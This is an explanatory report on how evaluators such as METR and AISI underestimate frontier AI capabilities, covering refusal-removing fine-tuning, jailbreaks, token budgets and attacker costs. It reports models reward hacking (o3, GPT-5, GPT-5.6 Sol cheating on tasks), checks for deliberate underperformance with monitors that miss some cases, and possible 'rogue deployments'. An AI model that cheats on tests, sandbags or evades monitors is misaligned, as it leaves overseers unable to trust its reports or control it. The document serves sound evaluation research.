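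### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

METR's 2024 study did not show what a team could achieve with better training tools. OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss partly answers that question, because Wallace and colleagues had the weights, the company's reinforcement learning system and a large computing budget.

To imitate a capable attacker, the team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and after the team adjusted some training settings, the model kept its scores on general science questions. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while reasoning, and collected specialist material from public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team therefore had another model, o3, insert errors into published procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find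 them.

Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and web browsing. The extra training did not bring the model to expert level at laboratory troubleshooting. On a new test that scientists wrote from their own unpublished procedures, the model still scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player exploits a security flaw to find hidden text. It then tested the model on professional-level challenges that were not in the training set. The score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it was still 3 points below o3's. In a harder test on simulated networks, none of the models tested completed any of the attacks without hints.

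Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as waiting on slow commands or giving up too early, which OpenAI had tried to train away before the hacking work began.

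Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3 and tried a scaffold that chose the best of several possible actions at each step. None of these additional methods improved the score by more than four percentage points. OpenAI gained little on hacking even without the restricted interface that might explain METR's small gain in 2024. This makes METR's tentative conclusion more credible, although gpt-oss is a single model that OpenAI had already trained heavily as an agent.

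An outside team that could only prompt the released model would have missed a great deal of its capability in biology but hardly any in hacking. The team could have recovered some of the biology score without training, for example by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI used them on rival open models, though a tester can't be sure that a jailbroken answer is the model's best.

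OpenAI may also have underestimated the worst case. Its training data covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real-world "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Its scaffolds were simple, and it did not put back the dangerous material it had filtered out of the original training data. The missing material may not have mattered much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for a similar model, o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests after the same training to reduce refusals.

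### Telling refusal from inability

Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 40. It might know none of the refused answers or all of them, so its ability could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. A tester could assume that it would do as well on the refused questions as on the others, which gives

45 / (45 + 15) = 75%

But models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest. If a helpful-only version answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly, the tester learns that refusals lowered the score by about 15 points and that the model can't answer the other 40, at least in this set-up.

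This calculation assumes that the helpful-only version is otherwise as capable as the original. Poor training could make it less capable, and the tester would then mistake the damage for a limit of the original model. A simple check is to test both versions on harmless questions.

How much the helpful-only and ordinary versions of a model differ depends on the subject. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology, but the ordinary one for hacking, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. The ordinary version would be a poor substitute in newer products with cyber classifiers, such as the ones that blocked testers' prompts to Claude Fable 5. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 on exploit development with closed American models that had their system-level safeguards switched off. Switching off these external filters does not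 necessarily amount to having a helpful-only version, because a model can still refuse as a result of its training.

Refusals are also becoming harder to recognise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give a safe, partly helpful answer where earlier ones would have declined. Human reviewers preferred these answers, but if a model explains the general principle of a procedure and leaves out the dangerous details, a grader could easily conclude that it doesn't know them. A tester can count outright refusals in the transcripts, but may need a helpful-only version of the model to detect details the model has withheld.

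### Small budgets and narrow fields

Training can help more when the developer has done less of it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open coding model, without outside knowledge or a stronger model. They ran it once on 54 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students, kept the 33 successful attempts, and fine-tuned it on them. It then did consistently better on 36 new puzzles. Training for twice as long made its solutions less varied, which reduced the benefit of retrying after a failure.

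The most effective method didn't use fine-tuning. Instead, the model read its last failed attempt and rewrote the instructions for the next. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, the success rate rose from 58% to over 81%, an increase of more than 40% in relative terms. Part of that increase came from having more attempts. Any API customer can use this method on a task where success is easy to recognise, so a lack of access doesn't explain a tester's failure to try it.

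*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a small cybersecurity model before and after reinforcement learning. The model had already been through supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 5.8 points on a test of matching software flaws to their root causes and by 9.7 points on a test of identifying attack techniques, but made it slightly worse at writing code. The two cybersecurity tests measure knowledge that defenders need, not the ability to carry out an attack. The results suggest that specialised training can still produce moderate gains in a narrow field.

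The gains may be larger where a developer has deliberately left a field out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines Evo 2, a DNA sequence model whose developers excluded data that could help someone do harm. Fine-tuning could restore some of the missing abilities. Even without fine-tuning, a simple probe of the model's activations could predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A tester limited to Evo 2's ordinary outputs could have concluded that the filtering had worked.

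### Where fine-tuning access would help

Refusals caused the largest underestimate in the gpt-oss study, but evaluators can avoid them without fine-tuning access if the developer supplies a good helpful-only version of the model. Asking for that version is usually simpler than asking for fine-tuning access, since the developer needs one for its own tests. If the developer won't share it, evaluators can use fine-tuning instead.

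Fine-tuning access can add more in narrow fields, particularly when the evaluators have better data than the developer. Wallace and colleagues had no zero-days to train on. A government agency might have some, and by training on them could find an improvement that OpenAI missed. With only an API, the agency could describe the zero-days in prompts but couldn't train the model on them.

The expected gain from fine-tuning is small on general software and agent tasks if the developer has already trained the model well. An evaluator with a few weeks would probably gain more by fixing its scaffold and reading its failed runs. This may not apply to a new kind of task or an unfinished checkpoint. Evaluators often can't tell beforehand how well the developer has trained a model for a given task.

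The kind of access matters too. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning and found that supervised fine-tuning did not help with hacking. A service like the one METR used in 2024 would not have let an outside team repeat the main experiment. Even with the right service, the team would need a large computing budget, so most nonprofits would still be limited, partly by resources instead of access.

Developers can also do the training and let outsiders test the result. SecureBio tested the biology version of gpt-oss this way and found that it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI also asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its training method. The reviewers received unpublished details and a one-hour question session, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. In response, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created a new troubleshooting test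 and tried a stronger scaffold for hacking. The reviewers evidently had enough expertise to improve the developer's elicitation. But OpenAI declined to use the stronger scaffold in all its evaluations because it expected little further gain, and reviewers can't check that judgement without running the tests themselves.

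## Experiments that raise the computing budget

Testers can also raise a score by letting the model use more tokens. An agent spends tokens whenever it reads a file, runs a command or works out what to do next. If it reaches the token limit before finishing the task, the run usually counts as a failure.

### Why a token cap lowers a score

A cap affects long tasks first. In June 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time that tasks take skilled people with the tokens that agents need. It covered 78 of the institute's hacking puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks, and used the cheapest success by any agent on each one. The results roughly followed a power law,

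tokens = a · T^b

where *T* is the human time and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs five times as many. The institute's own rounded examples imply steeper growth: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Individual tasks also vary a lot, so human time is only a rough guide to the budget a task needs.

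"The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network, shows how much a result can depend on the token cap. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and must steal data from a protected database, in 32 steps that include stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. According to the technology news site The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the newest ones were still improving steeply beyond 1 million tokens. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen every model fail. With up to 100 million, the best model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports.

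A tester can use extra tokens for one longer attempt or for several separate ones. Suppose the tester has 10 million tokens and the task needs at least 8 million. One long attempt might succeed, but ten attempts of 1 million each would all fail. On a shorter task, separate attempts may be better, because an agent that takes a wrong approach in one attempt can try a different one in the next. If each 1-million-token attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 89% of the time.

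*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, splitting the tokens among ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. A problem counts as solved if any of the ten attempts is correct, so someone using the model would still have to recognise the correct one.

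### The UK institute's experiments

AISI published its first results with large budgets in March 2026, after working with the AI security company Irregular. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed agents 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave agents a compaction tool, which let them keep track of more of their earlier work than a model can read at once. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

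The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. One can write this as

s(x) ≈ s₀ + k · log₂(x/x₀)

where *s₀* is the success rate at a starting budget *x₀*, and *k* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take almost four more doublings and about 660 million tokens. Each additional point costs more than the last, but a tester who stopped at 2 million would have reported 5%.

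The June study by McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended this beyond hacking. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five sets of tasks, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. The model could submit more than one answer in both conditions, but was told whether each answer was correct in only one of them. The study also reused AISI's results on 71 hacking puzzles and "The Last Ones", which brought the total to 12 models.

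For each model, the researchers plotted a curve of the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer within a given number of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound. The table shows how much scores rose when the budget increased from the top of other testers' typical range to the study's cap. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

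| Tasks | Usual budget, at most | Study's cap | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
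| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the study's cap was less than 40% above the usual maximum. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget almost doubled but scores hardly changed. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models.

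AISI's summary of this work reports a much larger gain on software tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is compatible with the table, which starts from higher budgets. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens would considerably underestimate a model on these tasks, while one who already uses the largest of the usual budgets would miss little.

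Some of the measured gains depend on the model being told which answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, the main analysis counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the task sets, though the effects of budget were similar. An attacker testing an exploit gets reliable feedback because the exploit either works or doesn't, but someone asking for medical advice has no such check.

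### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons for hacking. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but a fixed cap makes models comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A developer's staff would have the same problem with these tasks, so the underestimate comes from a choice about measurement and isn't evidence that AISI lacks access or skill.

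The June work nevertheless used a statistical fit to estimate horizons at larger budgets. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, AISI also found that the trend in progress was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

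The 14-hour horizon is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite had an estimated expert completion time of 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so replacing a few long tasks could change the horizon a lot. AISI had also timed experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The evidence that a larger budget reveals more ability is much stronger, since it doesn't depend on how long the tasks take people.

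If newer models gain more from extra tokens, testers can't measure the shortfall once and apply the same correction to later models. A token cap that lowered last year's model's score by five points might lower this year's by twenty. In the June study, newer models gained more from each additional token on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little sign of this on the other three sets of tasks.

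### Where extra tokens add little

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the models may have run out of relevant knowledge, but that the scaffold or the automated grader could also be responsible. They also found that models often gave a good answer on HealthBench and then replaced it with a worse one.

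The hacking results do not fully generalise to METR's software tasks, where larger budgets added little to measured performance. When METR (2026) compared Claude Code with its own scaffold, it worried that 8 million tokens might be too few for Claude Opus 4.5, because the model's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. Raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the estimated time horizon. METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

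MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing at test time to match the better-trained model. Extra tokens can therefore replace some training, but inefficiently, and the better-trained model still scores higher at any given computing budget.

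A plateau in one long attempt doesn't always show that a model has reached its limit. METR staff expected scores on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, to level off quickly as they added computing. Scores within a single attempt usually did, but taking the best of more and more attempts kept improving the result. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr points out that a scaffold could run the attempts and pick the best one automatically, because the agent can see its score on most of these tasks while it works. The same post describes a test that gives agents ten hours to train a small model. Some stop after two to four hours, although longer runs tend to do better. Raising the time limit would not help these agents unless someone also got them to keep working.

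### What changed after METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR tested GPT-4 agents with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, which it chose to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Because METR had not told the agents about the cap, it could calculate their success rates at smaller budgets by counting the runs that had succeeded within each one. All the agents' success rates had levelled off within the full budget, so a tester could reasonably have concluded that more tokens would be a waste of money.

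The models have since become much better at long tasks. According to AISI, earlier ones lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly, so a larger budget mostly led to more failed steps. AISI dates the improvement on hacking tasks to around November 2025, when new models began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Their scaffolds could also summarise earlier work, which keeps a long run from filling up the model's context. AISI can't say exactly how much each change contributed, but newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so better models must account for some of the improvement.

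The tasks were different too. METR's 2024 set was moderately easy for the agents of its time, and a model that can finish a task in 50,000 tokens gains nothing from a budget of 50 million. The early plateau probably described GPT-4's performance on those tasks accurately, but it doesn't show where a later model would level off, so testers have to measure that for each one.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple check. They compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and calculate

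(s(cap) − s(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below one percentage point as a plateau. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million, the result is about 6.6 points, so the tester should raise the cap or report the score as a lower bound. METR (2026) likewise considers a score at a fixed budget sufficient if the curve has reliably flattened, but not if spending more still helps.

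### Money, running time and permission

A tester may use a small computing budget because it lacks resources or because it lacks access. For a government institute testing a publicly available model, cost is often a minor obstacle. AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At the average price, running each of its 71 hacking puzzles five times would cost about $3,550.

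Longer tasks can cost far more. *MirrorCode*, a test that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, requires agents to rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 checks, though it may have seen the original program in training. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Epoch AI's regular evaluation has 30 tasks, with three attempts at each and a limit of 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. If every attempt cost $251, testing one model would cost about $22,600. One attempt at a larger task cost $2,600. METR helped pay for the project with a grant. Smaller groups without such support would still lack resources even if developers gave them every kind of access.

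A larger budget doesn't give evaluators more days with an unreleased model. The $2,600 attempt ran for 19 days, while most documented periods of pre-release access to recent models lasted about a week. Even if an attempt took only seven days, an evaluator with a week's access would have no time to set up the test or repeat it. The developer decides how long testers have, so this part of the shortfall is an access gap.

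The developer also controls how fast testers can work. API providers commonly set rate limits, which cap the number of tokens a customer can use per minute. If an evaluator ran AISI's 71 puzzles five times each and every attempt used its full 50 million tokens, the total would be 17.75 billion tokens. Finishing in five days would require about 2.5 million tokens per minute, around the clock, while finishing in four weeks would require about 440,000. Even a well-funded evaluator would have to run fewer attempts or allow fewer tokens for each one if its rate limit were too low.

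Interface restrictions can also make an agent use up its budget faster. METR's scaffold for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed several candidate actions at each step, but OpenAI's interface did not allow it to request them all at once, so the agent used more tokens per action. METR raised its cap to 32 million tokens to compensate. A tester with a fixed budget would have had to accept shorter attempts, and the problem would have looked like a lack of resources rather than a limit on access.

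Free credits from the developer are harder to classify as either resources or access. OpenAI gave METR substantial credits for the 2024 experiment, which made up for a lack of money and so reduced the resource gap. For an unreleased model, though, even a wealthy evaluator can get tokens only from the developer. The credits are then a form of access, and an evaluator that needs them has another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

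Raising the computing budget seems to depend less on expertise than on money or permission. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that other outside teams can copy: a basic scaffold, the default compaction method in AISI's free testing software, and a prompt inviting the model to improve its answer or try another approach. More elaborate ways of dividing the tokens might raise scores further, and a developer's staff may know which ones suit their model, but the study did not test this.

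Unreported budgets also make it hard to compare outsiders' scores with developers'. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed for the tests they used, including developers' announcements and model documentation, 42 gave no token limit. A developer may therefore report a higher score only because it let the model run for longer.

### How much an attacker would spend

Attackers pay for tokens too, so the highest score a model can reach at any price may overstate the risk from most of them. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $1 attempt at a hacking task succeeds 0.2% of the time, a $10 attempt 5% of the time and a $60 attempt 12% of the time. The cost per success is then $500, $200 and $500. A criminal who can keep trying would spend less per success on $10 attempts,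 even though $60 attempts succeed more often. AISI and Irregular saw a similar pattern in their own data, where the cost per success fell as the budget grew and then rose again.

For a lone criminal, a tester might therefore concentrate on budgets near the cheapest point. A state trying to break into one particular network may be willing to pay much more for a higher chance of success. METR suggests comparing the agent with a person on the same budget, and finding the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. Above that budget, an attacker would get more by hiring experts, though not every attacker can find experts willing to help.

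Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig's argument that securing a system now requires defenders to use more tokens finding its flaws than attackers will use exploiting them. AISI's simulated networks were undefended, so an agent could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. On a real network, repeated failures might alert the defenders before the agent had used up its budget.

A test budget that matches what attackers can spend today will soon be too small if token prices fall. After a hundredfold fall, an attempt that now costs $2,600 would cost $26, and anyone who had kept a copy of an open model could afford it. Testers of open models therefore need results at budgets well above what a typical attacker can pay when the model is released.

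## METR's test reports, 2024 to 2026

METR has tested models from the same few companies for years, so its reports show what changed as developers gave it more access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them written in partnership with a developer. The table covers the cases most relevant to underestimation, including some that METR published separately.

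| Model and date of report | Access and time | Result | What METR left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Simple scaffold, limited elicitation | Similar to people given 30 minutes per task | Better scaffolds or fine-tuning might fix many failures |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Four days of work on the scaffold | Level with the best public model | No upper limit on its ability |
| o3, April 2025 | A "relatively short time", simple scaffolds | Time horizon of about 1.5 hours | More elicitation would probably raise scores |
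| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks, with reasoning and a checklist of assurances | 2 hours 17 minutes | A sharp break in the trend |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks, with some visible reasoning and assurances | 2 hours 42 minutes | Deliberate underperformance, or a break in the trend |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | An early checkpoint, in a limited window | At least 16 hours | How far above 16 hours |
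| Internal models at four companies, May 2026 | Raw reasoning and non-public information | Could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" | More robust ones within months |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | API access, 38 hard tasks | Solved some tasks that no public model had | No upper limit from the tests alone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Version without safeguards, raw reasoning, set-up guide | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Which figure is closest to the truth |
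| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | API access for 10 business days, five tasks | Consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, according to Anthropic | Whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policy |

### Failures that a better set-up could fix

In August 2024, METR used GPT-4o to try out its method of sorting failures into spurious, real and trade-off. METR gave the model a scaffold with three tools: a command line, Python and a way to submit an answer. It ran the agent ten times on each of 77 tasks. The easiest, such as looking up a fact in Wikipedia, took people about a minute, and the longest, removing near-duplicates from a text dataset, took about 23 hours.

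Annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR judged 78 of these mistakes spurious (51%), 68 real and 6 trade-offs. In one run, the agent had to find the word that produced a given string of scrambled characters. It wrote a program to search for it, gave up after one attempt and submitted "fence". In another, a long series of blank characters broke a command. The most common mistake, in 43 runs, was ordinary bad reasoning.

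METR then tested whether fixing one kind of mistake would make failed runs succeed. It chose ten failures in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model propose several new actions, and continued with the first one that did not contain the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Half of the other six failed because the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens.

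If an agent fails 60 of 100 runs and half of those failures are spurious, turning 40% of the spurious failures into successes would raise its score from 40% to 52%. But the 40% rate comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and METR had picked those runs because the mistake looked easy to fix. A METR employee later estimated that a small amount of work would fix only about half of the failures METR called spurious.

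People also did the patching by hand. To check whether an automated scaffold might be able to do it, METR showed 20 cases to an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which recognised the unsupported step in all of them. This result doesn't show how often GPT-4 Turbo would have objected to a sound step. METR knew of no fix that would take a few hours and raise the score substantially, but thought that better scaffolding and fine-tuning could plausibly prevent many of the mistakes.

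The next report, five weeks later, was on o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. In METR's existing scaffold, o1-preview did much worse than GPT-4o. After four days of work on the scaffold, it matched the best public model METR had tested. METR concluded that o1-preview did not outperform that model, but said it could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do.

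A team that stopped after the first runs would have reported that OpenAI's new model was weaker than its old one. METR had the skill to correct this large underestimate and mainly needed time, since the four days of work required no additional access to the model. OpenAI's staff had presumably learnt during development how the model handled tools, and a few pages of advice from them might have replaced much of the trial and error.

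METR was right not to treat its final score as a limit, because other developers' scaffolds substantially improved o1-preview's coding performance after its release. Nobody knows what OpenAI's own staff would have scored with the model on METR's tasks, so the case doesn't show how large a gap remained after the four days.

METR's January 2025 update covered a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the full successor to o1-preview. METR had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released. Its staff again found that many failures looked spurious and that modest tuning helped. They expected outside scaffolds to improve o1 after release, as had happened with o1-preview. METR had therefore seen the same kind of underestimate with successive models, and could predict that it was likely but not how large it would be.

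### Reading the model's reasoning

METR again had little time when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had used only simple scaffolds and expected higher performance with more elicitation. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

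In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader asked whether o3 had scored higher because its limit was 16 million tokens per task, while the Claude model's was 2 million. A METR employee replied that METR had originally chosen 2 million as high enough not to matter, and did not expect a larger budget to help much, but he conceded that the choice might be out of date.

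o3 also cheated. To find the cheating, METR had to work mostly from what the model did and how it scored. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff first looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. When they found cheating in three groups of tasks, they read every run in those groups and discovered many more attempts, because a lot of the cheating had failed and left the score low. This method doesn't work on tasks where the highest possible score is 1, since a cheat looks the same as an honest success. For those, METR had another model read the transcripts. Both methods raised many false alarms.

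With GPT-5, METR could also read the model's reasoning, and it had an AI system review that reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of cheating, which showed that some of GPT-5's apparent successes were undeserved. The new access revealed no large hidden ability and gave METR a reason to doubt that there was one.

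The strength of the evidence against deliberate underperformance depends on how good the review was. In a separate test on artificial examples, METR's GPT-5-based monitor caught 79% of the reasoning that showed sandbagging. If each such run had an independent 21% chance of being missed, the monitor would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so even a modest number of transcripts would be reassuring. But the calculation applies only to a model that writes down its intention to underperform, and real cases may be harder to recognise than artificial ones.

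OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested GPT-5. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its capability results and its reading of the model's reasoning were not misleading. This access was easy for OpenAI to give because it required no new interface and exposed no weights.

### What the developer's assurances added

According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025, a version with visible reasoning the next day, and a second checkpoint on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one, but warned a day later that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Although METR nominally had two weeks of access, it collected its main results after OpenAI's warning and submitted a preliminary report on 14 November,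 two days after it.

OpenAI gave METR assurances about some things that METR could not have learned by testing. The company said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. It also said it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

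The statement about elicitation matters most for comparing outsiders with developers. If it was true, OpenAI's staff had no secret method that would have drastically changed METR's result, and any advantage they had was smaller or harder to put into words. But the word "drastically" does not rule out several moderate improvements that add up. METR did not verify the statements and assumed they were true for its assessment.

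METR then checked how much its own choices might have lowered the score. It read many failed runs of the earlier checkpoint and found that some tasks were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. It also examined 385 runs for cheating. A monitor flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed 14 of those.

| How METR scored the runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, cheating counted as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes |
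| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

Together, the changes almost doubled the estimate. METR noted that checking only failed runs for faults biases the result upwards, because it misses tasks that were too easy. Removing the faulty tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, so these faults did not hide any improvement between the two models.

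Even a twofold underestimate would not have changed METR's conclusion. METR projected that OpenAI's models could reach a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026 in a bad case, and treated 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. It considered a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or keep itself running outside human control. The same error would matter more as models approached the dangerous level.

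OpenAI's own agent software did not reveal hidden ability either. METR's preliminary test with Codex put the horizon at under an hour, much worse than with METR's scaffold. METR suspected that the company had designed Codex for a different kind of work. (METR's later comparison, with GPT-5, found no significant difference.)

The check for sandbagging was weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and its monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. Only 31 of the transcripts came from METR's AI research tasks, and the rest from tests of misbehaviour. OpenAI's version with visible reasoning lacked "zero data retention", a guarantee that the company would not keep the prompts. METR requires that guarantee for its private tasks, which probably explains why it could not read the reasoning in most of its main tests. A tester may therefore be given access to a model's reasoning but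 be unable to use it in the tests where it would be most useful.

### Running out of difficult tasks

In April 2025, a participant in the discussion of METR's o3 results calculated that time horizons would reach 16 hours in about a year if they kept doubling every three and a half months. METR's tasks would then be too easy to measure horizons that long. The forecast was almost exactly right.

METR had tried to prepare for more capable models by enlarging its task collection. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the collection grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or longer grew from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the time horizon estimate to 2.3 times. In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested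 during a limited window earlier in the year. On the same day, it added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

A month later, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 only 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping the model's failures would quickly show an upper limit. The model did better than the early Mythos Preview checkpoint and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR could not set an upper limit and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

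When a model solves most of the tasks, a better scaffold or fine-tuning can't raise the score much. More access to the model doesn't help either, and Anthropic's staff would have reached the same ceiling on METR's tasks. Evaluators need more long tasks with reliable scoring, which are slow and expensive to produce. However, a developer also has evidence that doesn't depend on a set of tasks, because its staff use the model at work every day.

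METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement may well have been correct, but METR could no longer base it on the model's failures alone and relied partly on the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

By June 2026, OpenAI was supplying much of what METR had lacked in earlier tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, updated answers to a questionnaire, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex. Such a guide addresses the kind of problem that had taken up four days of METR's time with o1-preview.

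METR still did not get a usable time horizon, because the estimate ranged from about 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

The way the time horizon is calculated explains why scoring matters so much. METR's curve relates the success rate *p* on tasks of length *t* to the horizon *h*. Solving it for *h* gives

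h = t · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

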